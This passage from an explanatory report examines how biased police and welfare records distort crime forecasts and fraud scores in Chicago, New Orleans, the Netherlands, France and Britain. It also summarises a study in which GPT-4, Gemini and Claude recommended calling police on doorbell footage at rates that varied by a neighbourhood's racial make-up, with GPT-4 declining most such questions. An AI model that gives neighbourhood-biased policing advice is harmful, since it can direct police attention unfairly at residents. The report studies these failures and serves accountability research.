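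| New Orleans | Unlawful stops and arrests, discrimination, 2005–2011 | Palantir | Used the force's data |
| New York | Biased stops and arrests, 2003–2012 | HunchLab and others | HunchLab used past crime data |
| Newark | Unlawful stops, theft by officers, 2007–2012 | PredPol, RTMDx | PredPol used crime data, RTMDx possibly biased data |
| Philadelphia | Biased stop and frisk, 2005–2010 and 2017 | HunchLab and an earlier pilot | Pilot used the force's data |
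| Seattle | Excessive force, 2009–2011 | PredPol | Used crime data from 2008 onwards |
| Suffolk County, New York | Biased policing of Latinos, 2004–2011 | Unknown product | News reports that a system existed |

Richardson and colleagues count nine places where data from the unlawful period were available to a forecasting system and four where the evidence was inconclusive. The count is slightly inconsistent, since they introduce Maricopa County as one of the nine but mark it as unclear in their table.

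"Available" means only that a force held such records and that someone was building or running a system that could have used them. Availability is weak evidence that the misconduct distorted the particular records the system needed. In Miami, the finding was that officers fired their guns too readily, which would not necessarily change where burglaries appear on a map. In Seattle, the US Justice Department raised serious concerns about racial bias but made no finding of it.

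The type of offence matters here as much as it did in the comparison with surveys. Suppose a district has 1,000 recorded drug offences and 500 of them come from unlawful searches. A drug forecast for that district will be about twice as high as it would be without those searches. The searches will not affect a forecast trained only on reported burglaries.

To measure the effect directly, Richardson and colleagues would have had to refit each system without the suspect records and compare the two sets of forecasts, which they could not do from public documents. They established that many forces had reason to distrust their data and that few forces or suppliers had publicly dealt with the problem, but they only inferred the effect on the forecasts.

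### Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County

The most direct evidence comes from Chicago. In 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois concluded from the police's own records that many street stops were unlawful and that stops fell disproportionately on Black residents. The Justice Department then reviewed records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional force. It also found officers' reports that contradicted video or other evidence. Some of those reports had led to false arrests and convictions.

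During the same years, Chicago police were using the Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. At least four of its eight inputs came from arrests: a person's age at their latest arrest, and their number of arrests for violence, for weapons and for drugs. Others counted how often the person had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault. The version the city released in 2017 listed 398,684 people, and 56% of Chicago's Black men under 30 had a score. More than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, yet almost 70% of that group had a high-risk score.

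City documents thus show that the list used arrest records from a period of unlawful policing. Richardson and colleagues did not estimate how much those arrests raised anyone's score. A record of being shot also does not depend on an officer's choice the way a drug arrest does. Because the list rated people, it cannot show how the same records would affect forecasts for places.

An evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that people on an early version of the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form officers fill out after a street stop, over the following year. Most officers had received no guidance on what to do with the scores and made more contact with the people listed. This is one half of a feedback loop. The other half, in which the extra contact affects later scores, is less certain because contact cards were not among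 the list's published inputs and the extra contacts had no direct effect on arrests.

The link in New Orleans depends on more inference. The Justice Department reported in 2011 that disparities in the arrests of young people were too large for differences in offending alone to plausibly explain. It also found that officers had failed to investigate violence against women properly, so the records probably overcounted offences by some groups of young people and undercounted violence against women. The following year, the city began using Palantir's software under a free contract. City officials' presentation slides list emergency calls, police reports and cards from street encounters among the software's data, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had corrected these for the problems in the federal report.

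They also saw evidence in the results. According to city documents, the victims and perpetrators of violence that the system identified were "overwhelmingly young, African American, male", the same group that police had targeted. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible. An accurate list of people involved in shootings might have had the same make-up, and only a comparison with a source such as hospital records could show which explanation is right. New Orleans ended the contract in 2018.

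Maricopa County, Arizona, is the weakest of the three cases. In 2013 a federal court found that its sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers. There is no evidence that the office ran a forecasting system, but four cities in the county had used or tested one. One of them, Mesa, supplied crime data to PredPol and shared a regional police database with the sheriff. It is unknown whether any of the sheriff's records reached PredPol. Richardson and colleagues say they have no current evidence of dirty data in any of the four systems.

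Even if PredPol had received the sheriff's records, biased traffic stops would have had little effect on its burglary forecasts. Underreporting could have mattered more. The Justice Department said the sheriff's conduct had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes. That would lower the forecasts for Latino neighbourhoods, as low reporting did for some districts in the Bogotá simulation.

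### Whether reports from the public are cleaner

Suppliers answer such criticism by leaving out the records that depend most on officers' choices. PredPol said it excluded drug offences and traffic citations. HunchLab's makers said that for minor disorder they preferred calls from the public, which they considered free of enforcement bias. Richardson and colleagues object that police still decide what to write down after a call, and that callers have their own biases.

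There is good evidence for the first objection. The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the error became known only in 2015, when the force was already working with PredPol. Nobody has shown that PredPol used those records. In New York, more than a hundred retired senior officers told researchers that pressure to cut crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. An audit commissioned by the force later confirmed that officers had downgraded offences.

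Downgrading makes a place look safer, so it works against the error that critics of over-policing usually describe. If every precinct downgraded equally, the ranking of places would not change, but a precinct that downgraded far more than its neighbours could fall in the ranking.

On the second objection, Richardson and colleagues cite a study of non-emergency complaints in New York. Complaints about matters such as noise rose most in low-income neighbourhoods of colour that had a large influx of white residents. Summonses and arrests were also three times as likely there as in neighbourhoods without one. A model trained on these calls could forecast more minor disorder because the residents had changed, even if people behaved no differently on the street. The objection is much weaker for car theft.

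Richardson and colleagues conclude that deleting known bad records would not be enough. Police forces have little incentive to find them, and deletion cannot restore offences that nobody recorded. Brantingham argues instead that researchers should work to detect and correct biases in police data rather than reject the data outright. Much of the disagreement is about how much of a database misconduct affects. Richardson and colleagues presume that proven misconduct makes a jurisdiction's other police data suspect. That is a sensible reason to demand an audit, but the three cases do not show that records of unlawful drug searches and reports of stolen cars are equally unreliable.

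### A forecast that also measured enforcement

Chicago police stopped using the Strategic Subject List in 2019. In 2022, Rotaru and co-authors at the University of Chicago published a new crime forecast for the city. Ziosi and Pruss (2024) studied the reaction to it in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, and no police force had adopted it at the time of their study. By their account, the researchers used public logs of violent and property crime to learn how events in one part of the city tend to precede events in others. The researchers tested the forecasts on the following year and repeated the analysis for seven other American cities.

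Rotaru and co-authors also modelled the number of arrests in each recorded incident. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too, but in poor areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. As an invented example, if recorded crimes rose from 100 to 120 in each of two districts, arrests might rise from 20 to 26 in the wealthy one and fall from 20 to 17 in the poor one. The researchers called this enforcement bias and attributed it to a shortage of officers and a tendency to put wealthier neighbourhoods first. They suggested that the city allocate patrols according to need.

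This finding and that of the Oakland study, in which police recorded far more drug crime in poor districts, can both hold because they measure different things. Officers can search many people in a neighbourhood for drugs and still solve few of its robberies. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared violent crime across American cities.

The explanation is less certain than the pattern, because poor areas could also have fewer arrests if witnesses there distrust the police and will not talk. The finding also relies on police logs to count crimes. Rotaru and co-authors warned that "no amount of scrubbing or clever statistical controls can reliably erase" the biases in such logs. Their crime forecast used incidents rather than arrests, so the gap in arrests alone would not make it wrong.

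### Opposed readings in Chicago

Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, most of them from the Chicago area. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five came from the public sector, including two police officers. Eight knew the forecast directly. Several of the others had never come across it and talked about policing more generally.

Some researchers and both officers thought the city needed to distribute its police better. A senior academic said that violent neighbourhoods were over-policed and under-policed at the same time, and that people living there asked for more officers. This group wanted patrols to go where they were needed, but did not agree that software should direct them. One of the forecast's developers did not want police to use it for that purpose. One officer feared that such tools would keep colleagues at their desks and off the street, where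 their presence made people feel safe.

The other officer did not accept that there was any bias to correct. He said that nearly all the victims and people involved in crime in the areas concerned were Black or Latino, and that "we're there because the data says that's where we need to be." He wanted his department to try the new forecast. His argument is reasonable for shootings, which leave victims police can count, but circular for drug possession.

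A county commissioner blamed the prejudice of individuals and pointed to bias training for police and judges. Other interviewees wanted people from heavily policed communities to help build the systems. A member of an organisation that supports people leaving prison doubted that involving community members would help unless they were also trained in how biased systems work.

Several people in community organisations rejected forecasting altogether. One, who had personal experience of the criminal justice system, said the software could not be neutral and that people who looked like them would bear the consequences. The senior academic who favoured moving patrols also saw little use for the algorithm, since the city could have reached the same conclusion about enforcement without it.

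Others wanted to apply the methods to the police. One research group had used freedom of information requests to publish data on police misconduct in Chicago. It had also worked with victims of police violence to build a program that sorted complaints by type. The program's categories matched residents' descriptions more closely than the department's own labels did, such as "operation and personnel violation".

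Many community workers thought the finding reflected segregation and decades of underinvestment. They wanted money for health, jobs and other local needs, but differed on where to begin. One proposed clearing criminal records after some time, while another wanted to start with the social conditions that lead to crime.

These interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people and found many of them through earlier interviewees. The two researchers also oppose developing such tools, and conclude that a response centred on affected communities would leave no room for crime prediction. That conclusion goes further than 18 interviews can support. One community worker regretted calls for more policing but acknowledged that many older Black residents who worried about safety were making them.

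Part of the dispute is about whether police presence deters crime, which arrest figures cannot show. People who wanted more patrols assumed that officers would deter crime, while one community organiser saw police presence as enforcement rather than deterrence. The Pittsburgh experiment suggests that deterrence depends partly on what officers do when they arrive.

### Forecasting in Britain

For *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK used freedom of information requests to find out which British police forces had made predictions about crime. It found at least 33, about three quarters of the country's territorial forces. Of these, 32 had predicted where crime would happen and 11 had assessed individuals, so ten had done both. Amnesty argued that the systems reproduce racial profiling and called for a ban on both kinds of prediction.

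The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, replied that the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime. This defence depends on reported crime being a fair measure of offending, which is the point in dispute. Amnesty's count shows how common the practice is, not how often forecasts are wrong.

The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) reviews British research on factors associated with higher demand on the police, meaning events that require them to act. It covers 62 papers and 1,114 statistical analyses. It links deprivation and inequality to more burglary, robbery and theft, and unemployment to more violent crime. Its purpose is to establish associations, not causes.

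Differences in reporting could explain some of these associations, and the review's grades do not resolve this. The review rates the evidence for a predictor as good if there are at least seven analyses, even if all of them use records with the same bias.

Another British study, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day. Working in mixed groups, they rated 13 uses of AI, including forecasting, as low, medium or unacceptable risk, with racial bias as the main concern.

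All three groups that rated hotspot mapping called it a medium risk, to be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Participants liked the idea of planning where to send officers, but they objected to using arrest data as the main input and to treating arrests as the goal. They also worried about feedback loops and about crime moving elsewhere. They wanted wider sources of data, and forecasts that both the police and other public services could use. All four groups that rated scores predicting whether a person will reoffend found them unacceptable.

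The result suggests that people who know about racial bias in policing can accept place-based forecasts under certain conditions. It does not represent British opinion, since most participants came through the networks of a police programme on race. The organisers also gave them information sheets describing known risks, so their concern about feedback loops is not independent evidence that such loops occur.

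### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act treats forecasts about people and forecasts about places differently. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It does not ban tools that support a human judgement already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Under the European Commission's guidelines, forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban because they do not assess a particular person. A system could fall within the ban if it used a neighbourhood's score to profile someone who lived there.

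The Act puts some other police tools in a high-risk category. Jorgensen and colleagues note that these tools require impact assessments, transparency and human oversight, although critics consider the exceptions for law enforcement too broad. Under the rules for this category, developers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. But the list of high-risk police tools does not mention forecasts of places, so the rule on feedback loops may not apply to a product like PredPol, even though it is the most relevant provision.

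Britain is outside the Act and relies mostly on voluntary guidance. A 2025 handbook from the National Police Chiefs' Council advises forces to work out which groups a system could affect differently, but gives little detail on how to test for those differences. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithms they use, but police forces don't have to, and only two police records had appeared by 2025.

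British police forces have a general legal duty to consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check facial recognition software for bias. The duty also applies when a force adopts a forecast. In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the London police's newer facial recognition policy because it found that the policy placed sufficient limits on officers, but that case did not concern forecasting.

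American limits on place-based forecasting are largely local. Oakland banned predictive policing in early 2021, a few months after Santa Cruz. A ban on software does not stop a police department from using a map of past crime to decide where to patrol, and that map can contain the same label bias.

Court-supervised reform agreements could restrict the use of data from periods of unlawful policing. Richardson and colleagues found that none of the agreements they reviewed did this, and they recommend that future agreements do. Choosing which dates to exclude would be difficult. In Maricopa County, university researchers found that in 2015 and 2016 Latino drivers were still more likely to be searched or arrested after a stop, so a rule that excluded only records from before the 2013 court order would have kept biased records from those later years.

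## Welfare-fraud scoring and language models that judge neighbourhoods

Welfare agencies, like police forces, search some neighbourhoods more than others and keep records of what they find. Some agencies train models on past investigations to decide whom to investigate next. Language models can judge a neighbourhood without an enforcement database, using associations learned from large collections of text and images. Either kind of model could misjudge a poor or minority area, but not always for the same reason as a crime-forecasting model.

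### SyRI and the Dutch "problem districts"

The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, to look for benefit and tax fraud by comparing records from different agencies. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including housing, debts, education and civic integration requirements. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court judgment that struck down this law, describes how the software awarded points for each warning sign and flagged cases above a cut-off, after which government analysts decided which ones merited investigation. The government kept the actual warning signs secret, but one example it gave was a person who received social assistance as a single householder and a health allowance as part of a couple.

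Officials chose the neighbourhood before the software scored anyone. Between 2008 and 2014, 19 of 21 completed projects with SyRI or its precursors focused on particular neighbourhoods. The government confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". Even fair scoring could therefore find fraud only in those districts. The organisations that sued the government argued that such searches confirm a district's bad reputation.

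The court ruled against SyRI because the law did not make the system transparent enough to justify the intrusion into private life. The judges saw a risk that it would link people to fraud because of low social status or an immigrant background, but they could not check whether it did because the government had not disclosed the model. They also assumed that SyRI was not using self-learning methods at the time. SyRI is therefore a documented case of uneven searching, but not of a model that learned from uneven records. Feedback was still possible, because the law required agencies to report their investigation results and the minister to use them to evaluate the risk model.

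The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in *The Algorithm Addiction* that, after the ruling, the government kept using a slightly adapted SyRI in some of the country's most vulnerable neighbourhoods. According to its *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024), at least six projects had profiled the poorest neighbourhood in the city of Breda. One data protection officer warned colleagues, "We will find fraud here because we have looked". In November 2023 the government announced a halt to all neighbourhood-based projects against benefit fraud.

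### How a score learns from past investigations

Rotterdam trained a model on the results of past welfare-fraud investigations. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk score, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some investigations involved home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and its training data, some of which the city had disclosed by accident.

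The training data covered roughly 12,700 people the city had already investigated, each labelled by whether investigators had found a violation. The model consisted of 500 small decision trees, each sorting people by up to nine questions about their characteristics. It learned which characteristics distinguished people with a violation from people without one.

Unlike police records, these data include the people whom investigators cleared, so investigating more people in a neighbourhood does not by itself make its residents look riskier. But the way officials choose whom to investigate can still introduce error. In the hypothetical example below, 20% of recipients in each of two neighbourhoods have broken a rule.

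| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Violations if officials choose people at random | 80 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Violations if A's cases come from tips that are right half the time | 200 (50%) | 20 (20%) |

If officials choose cases at random, a map of violations shows four times as many in A as in the other area, but a model that uses the percentages correctly rates the two areas the same. If A's cases come from tips, the model rates A's residents 2.5 times as risky as the other area's, unless the model's inputs show which cases began with a tip. This form of label bias depends on how officials select cases, not just how many they select.

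The people in Rotterdam's training data had been investigated for different reasons. Some were chosen at random, and others because of anonymous tips, the model's own rankings or "theme investigations" of particular groups, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had a violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Selection therefore raised the overall violation rate considerably, but these figures do not show which neighbourhoods it made look worse. Investigating everyone in one area could even make its residents look lower-risk than people investigated because of tips.

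The city retrained the model every year on data that included people the model had selected, which could create a feedback loop. The loop would work differently from one in crime forecasting, because choosing people by score doesn't automatically raise the share of violations among them. But it leaves few new cases from low-scoring groups, so if the model underestimates the risk in one of those groups, there will be little new data to correct the mistake.

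The data also created a risk of overfitting in the strict sense. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880. Age was the model's most important input, so its scores for young people were based partly on a very small group.

### What the tests in Rotterdam found

The model had 315 inputs, including nine for the district where a person lived and about 20 for language. Other inputs recorded how long someone had lived at an address and what caseworkers thought of their appearance. Language can act as a proxy for ethnic background, just as a postcode can act as a proxy for race.

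Lighthouse Reports first compared the scores of different groups in the training data. The journalists then made copies of the data in which they changed only one characteristic for everyone. Changing all the inputs for Dutch proficiency from strong to poor made people 2.2 times as likely to score above the high-risk cut-off. Changing only whether they had passed the language requirement made them more than 1.5 times as likely.

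The journalists also tested combinations of characteristics. Among those involving addresses, high-scoring profiles included a person in shared housing in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background, while low-scoring profiles included someone living alone in a district with fewer migrants. These profiles differ in both housing and district, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the neighbourhood. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model flagged them more than five times as often as when they gave everyone the characteristics of a single Dutch man.

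These tests show that the model used characteristics linked to background. They could not determine whether its scores were too high for migrants, because the city withheld the labels needed to compare scores with violations. Even with the labels, a higher rate of recorded violations could reflect either behaviour or how officials chose cases.

The evidence that the model performed poorly overall is stronger. According to the city's own documents, it was 50% better than random selection. If that refers to how often investigations found a violation, about 31% would have found one, so more than two thirds of the people investigated would have broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

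Rotterdam's code included a check for whether any district was over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used this check. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and said similar internal assessments had found bias it could not remove.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with a model that predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. It used only 15 inputs, none of which explicitly stated gender, ethnic background or other protected characteristics. But the city trained it on past investigations. Lighthouse Reports examined the model using results that the city calculated from confidential records.

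The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

The model's mistakes differed from the caseworkers'. Under the city's existing process, applicants with a foreign nationality appeared less likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly investigated. Training on past decisions can therefore create a bias that was not visible in those decisions, or reverse a visible one.

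By another measure, the model did worse on Dutch applicants. Its flags were wrong for 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33% of the non-Dutch ones. But it flagged a much larger share of non-Dutch applicants, so it wrongly flagged a larger share of them even though each flag was more likely to be right. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

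Amsterdam changed the weights of cases in the training data, which nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the earlier applications. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, however, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain this reversal. The city shelved the model that November.

Re-examining cases gave Amsterdam a better test than a comparison with old records, but the outcome still depended partly on staff's opinion of whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

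### Random checks in France

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, removed the selection problem from its latest model by training it on 12,000 households that it had chosen at random and checked. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the model, which local offices began using in January 2026. The model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least 600 euros over at least six months, which was true of 18% of the sample.

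Police forces cannot copy this method directly. A benefits agency can draw a random sample from its list of everyone it pays and investigate each case, but police have no list of all offences to sample from. Benefits investigators can also use payslips and bank statements to check whether a payment was correct, whereas an officer who finds nothing on a patrol does not know whether an offence happened there at another time. Benefit checks can still miss undeclared cash income, so the labels are better than police records but not perfect.

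CNAF also left out nationality, gender, previous checks and address. It said that nothing in the benefit rules could explain why an address would make overpayment more likely, all else being equal. According to a question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the older model had raised scores for people in "disadvantaged" neighbourhoods. CNAF will keep the new model unchanged for several years instead of retraining it on the checks it prompts, which prevents a feedback loop.

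The model can still give poor areas higher scores on average, because receiving the minimum income benefit raises a household's score and such households are unlikely to be spread evenly across a city. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that 25 organisations are asking France's highest administrative court to ban the algorithm. They object that the scoring directs suspicion at people with low incomes or no job. Random checks do not resolve this objection, because even an accurate forecast can place most of the burden of investigation on poor households. CNAF (2025) records that its ethics committee discussed why single parents were over-represented among high scores.

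Outsiders can at least examine the new model. In a court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) notes that CNAF has published the four programs that calculate the score, including the weight of each input. The judges in the SyRI case had no such information.

### British fraud models

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to check requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found "minimal concerns of discrimination" but said the department would retrain the model. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over for review, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. Age was the only protected characteristic for which the department had fully measured the potential for discrimination.

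In August 2026, the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, said it was satisfied with the department's safeguards against unnecessary bias (IMA, 2026). Its conclusion concerns nationality, so it does not show whether the model makes more mistakes in some neighbourhoods than in others.

Some local councils have used a benefit-fraud score that draws on location more directly. According to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, the score included postcode profiles with names such as "Ethnicity Central" and "Multicultural Metropolitan". This suggests that information about an area's ethnic make-up could enter the score, but doesn't show how much it changed anyone's result.

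### Language models and home-camera footage

A language model can produce a judgement about a neighbourhood even without enforcement records. Jain, Calacci and Wilson tested this in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), using 928 videos from Ring doorbell cameras. Residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had posted the videos on a neighbourhood app in 2019. Each video showed one person, and people hired by the researchers to label the videos judged that 39% showed a theft or break-in.

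The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. They repeated each question three times and did not include the location in the prompts. They then matched each video to census data and compared majority-white areas with areas where fewer than half of residents were white.

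| Answers of "yes" | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening, all videos | 0.5% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Call the police, no crime shown | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| Call the police, crime shown, mostly white area | 35.3% | 64.7% | 47.9% |
| Call the police, crime shown, mostly minority area | 42.4% | 51.8% | 45.4% |

GPT-4 refused to answer about 28% of the time when asked whether a crime was happening and 81% of the time when asked whether to call the police. Its figures leave out these refusals. All three models recommended calling the police far more often than they identified a crime. When a video showed a crime, Gemini was significantly more likely to recommend a call in white areas. GPT-4 was less likely to do so, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. When a video showed no crime, none of the models' recommendations differed significantly between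 the two kinds of area.

Gemini's pattern reversed when the researchers used a regression to control for the activity, the time of day, the person's apparent gender and skin tone, and other features of the neighbourhood. GPT-4's pattern kept its direction and became statistically significant. Both models were then less likely to recommend calling the police in areas with more white residents. Between areas with 25% and 75% white residents, the estimates imply a difference of about 16 percentage points for GPT-4 and 8 for Gemini. Claude's estimate was in the same direction but was not significant. Darker skin did not significantly increase recommendations to call the police in any of the models.

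Gemini's results therefore do not show a single pattern of harsher treatment for minority areas. Recommending fewer calls when a theft takes place there would mean less protection, while recommending more calls in otherwise similar situations would mean more police attention. Jain and colleagues also found that the phrase "casing the property" was more typical of Gemini's answers about minority areas, while GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often in white areas.

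The experiment cannot show what in the videos caused these differences. The regression explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in answers and did not account for clothing or objects in the frame. Residents of different areas may also post different kinds of footage. The models presumably learned to associate some visual details with crime from their training material. That material may include news reports shaped by past policing, but the researchers did not trace where the associations came from.

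The comparison with crime forecasting is weak for language models. A crime forecast starts with counts from particular places, and an analyst can check how police collected them. A language model's associations come from a vast mixture of material, and there is no simple count to correct. Some questions about whether to call the police also have no correct answer, while there usually is one to whether an agency overpaid a claimant.

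A feedback loop is possible but hypothetical. If a camera system recommended calling the police more often in some neighbourhoods and residents followed its advice, police would log the calls as reports from the public. A forecasting model could then treat them as independent evidence of crime. Jain and colleagues tested general-purpose models, not a camera product that makes such recommendations.

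The three models date from late 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The percentages describe how the older versions behaved and should not be applied to models in use in 2026.

### Language models in mapping software

Planners can now use language models to query mapping software in ordinary English. Some tools also choose the data and carry out the analysis themselves. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026) reviews 52 sources on the risks of these systems and separates documented problems from imagined scenarios. The table makes the same distinction for four of the paper's concerns.

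| Concern | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Biased arrest data concentrate forecasts in over-policed areas | Documented in systems without language models |
| A language model invents a route on a map | Documented in about 25 out of 25 trials with GPT-4's image version |
| Different map units produce different hotspots | Long established in geography, hypothetical for language models |
| Emergency planners send vehicles along a road that does not exist | Hypothetical |

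The review's documented example of neighbourhood bias is predictive policing, not a language model misleading a planner. The fear is that a language model could introduce a similar error into a planning decision even without a crime database. Suppose a city official asks an assistant which neighbourhoods need more security cameras. If the assistant searches the city's crime records, its answer will inherit their errors. If it has no suitable data and relies on its training, its answer may instead reflect a neighbourhood's reputation.

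The official might not be able to tell the two cases apart, because both answers could sound equally confident. A log of the data the software looked up would help. The wording of the question could matter too. If the official asks for the worst "areas" without specifying their size, the model could rank either large districts or small blocks, which can produce different rankings.

Subramanian and Jain found no mature method for auditing such systems for bias between neighbourhoods. An overall fairness score can miss this bias because errors tend to cluster in particular areas. A tool could perform equally well for two ethnic groups across a city and still be consistently wrong about a few neighbourhoods.

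## Tests of methods to detect and correct the error

Researchers have proposed several ways to correct forecasts based on uneven records. Each requires something the records do not contain, such as the share of offences that officers find in each district, or a judgement about how a force should divide its patrols. Researchers usually test the corrected forecast against recorded crime, because they seldom have anything else to compare it with. A correction that brings a forecast closer to actual offending can therefore make it appear less accurate.

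### Choosing which records to use

A police force can leave out offences that officers mostly find themselves, such as drug possession, or train only on incidents that victims and witnesses reported. This requires knowing only how police learned of each incident. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, cite research in which victims or witnesses reported about 80% of the crimes known to police, and officers at the scene discovered about 6%. For most crimes with a victim, dropping the incidents that officers discovered would remove little data.

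Patrols then no longer add to the training data, which stops that feedback loop, but differences in reporting remain, as they did in the Bogotá simulation. Dropping discovered incidents can even make a forecast worse. Suppose again that districts A and B each have 1,000 offences, that officers find 200 in A and 50 in B, and that victims report 300 in A and 500 in B. With all records, A gets 48% of the patrols. With victims' reports alone, it gets 38%, which is further from the correct 50% because the extra discoveries in A had partly made up for its low reporting.

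Homicide data avoid most of these problems. Vital City's *Cities Aren't Putting Police Officers Where They're Needed Most* points out that crime statistics include almost every homicide, because a homicide leaves a body that officials can match against death records. But homicides are too rare to use for choosing patrol boxes. A city with 200 a year and 5,000 map cells averages one per cell every 25 years. Homicides are more useful for checking whether a forecast ranks large districts roughly correctly for serious violence.

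### Removing inputs that correlate with race

Newer products use many inputs besides past crime, and some can act as proxies for race. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to remove such inputs from ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's patrol software. Two of the five researchers worked for SoundThinking.

The software combines many decision trees. The researchers trained it on all its inputs and measured each input's gain and its correlation with an area's racial make-up. Gain is how much an input improves the trees' predictions. They discarded inputs with a fairly high correlation and a low gain. They then removed inputs whose combination of gain and correlation exceeded a set limit, retrained the model and checked again. They stopped when no input exceeded the limit, when accuracy fell too far, or after five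 rounds. They most often removed the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and the median household income.

The researchers ran this on the models in use at four unnamed police agencies. Their accuracy measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with a crime above one without. It did not change significantly in any of the four cities. (One sentence in the paper reports the opposite, apparently because the word "not" is missing.)

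Accuracy may have fallen only slightly because the removed inputs added nothing, or because the remaining ones supplied the same information. Einarsson and colleagues write that the method depends on such redundancy, and they often saw the gain of one input rise sharply after they removed a related one. Checking inputs one at a time also misses combinations, since two inputs that each correlate weakly with race can predict it well together. Saxena and colleagues cite research that found a similar approach, "repairing" proxies, ineffective in practice.

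Einarsson and colleagues tested the model's inputs and its accuracy, but left to later work whether patrols become equal between racial groups. The method also does not address label bias. If the remaining inputs still distinguish area A from area B, a model trained on 200 records from A and 50 from B will keep forecasting 200 and 50.

### Correcting the counts

An analyst who knows the detection rates can correct the records by dividing each district's count by its rate. District A's 200 records divided by 20% give 1,000 offences, and District B's 50 divided by 5% also give 1,000, so the two districts get equal patrols. The table shows the result if the analyst has the right rate for A but the wrong one for B.

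| Detection rate assumed for B | Estimated offences in A | Estimated offences in B | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction in either district | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| 5% (correct) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2,500 | 29% |

An analyst who assumes 10% still sends two thirds of the patrols to A, though this is better than no correction. One who assumes 2% makes B the over-policed district. If the assumed ratio of the two detection rates is wrong by some factor, the ratio of the estimates is wrong by the same factor. Since no survey measures detection rates, an analyst has to take them from a model, an experiment or a guess.

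Rescaling records magnifies chance variation even when the rates used are correct, which is why rescaled forecasts in Bogotá picked the wrong cells. A cell with a hundredth of B's offences has on average half a record a year. The correction counts each record as 20 offences, so the estimate for that cell will usually be either 0 or 20.

Missing records also distort a self-exciting model in a way that division cannot correct. If police never learn of a burglary, the model treats any later burglary that it triggered as a background event, and so underestimates how often one crime triggers another. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) develops a method for fitting these models, also called Hawkes processes, to incomplete records.

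### A model that estimates reporting for itself

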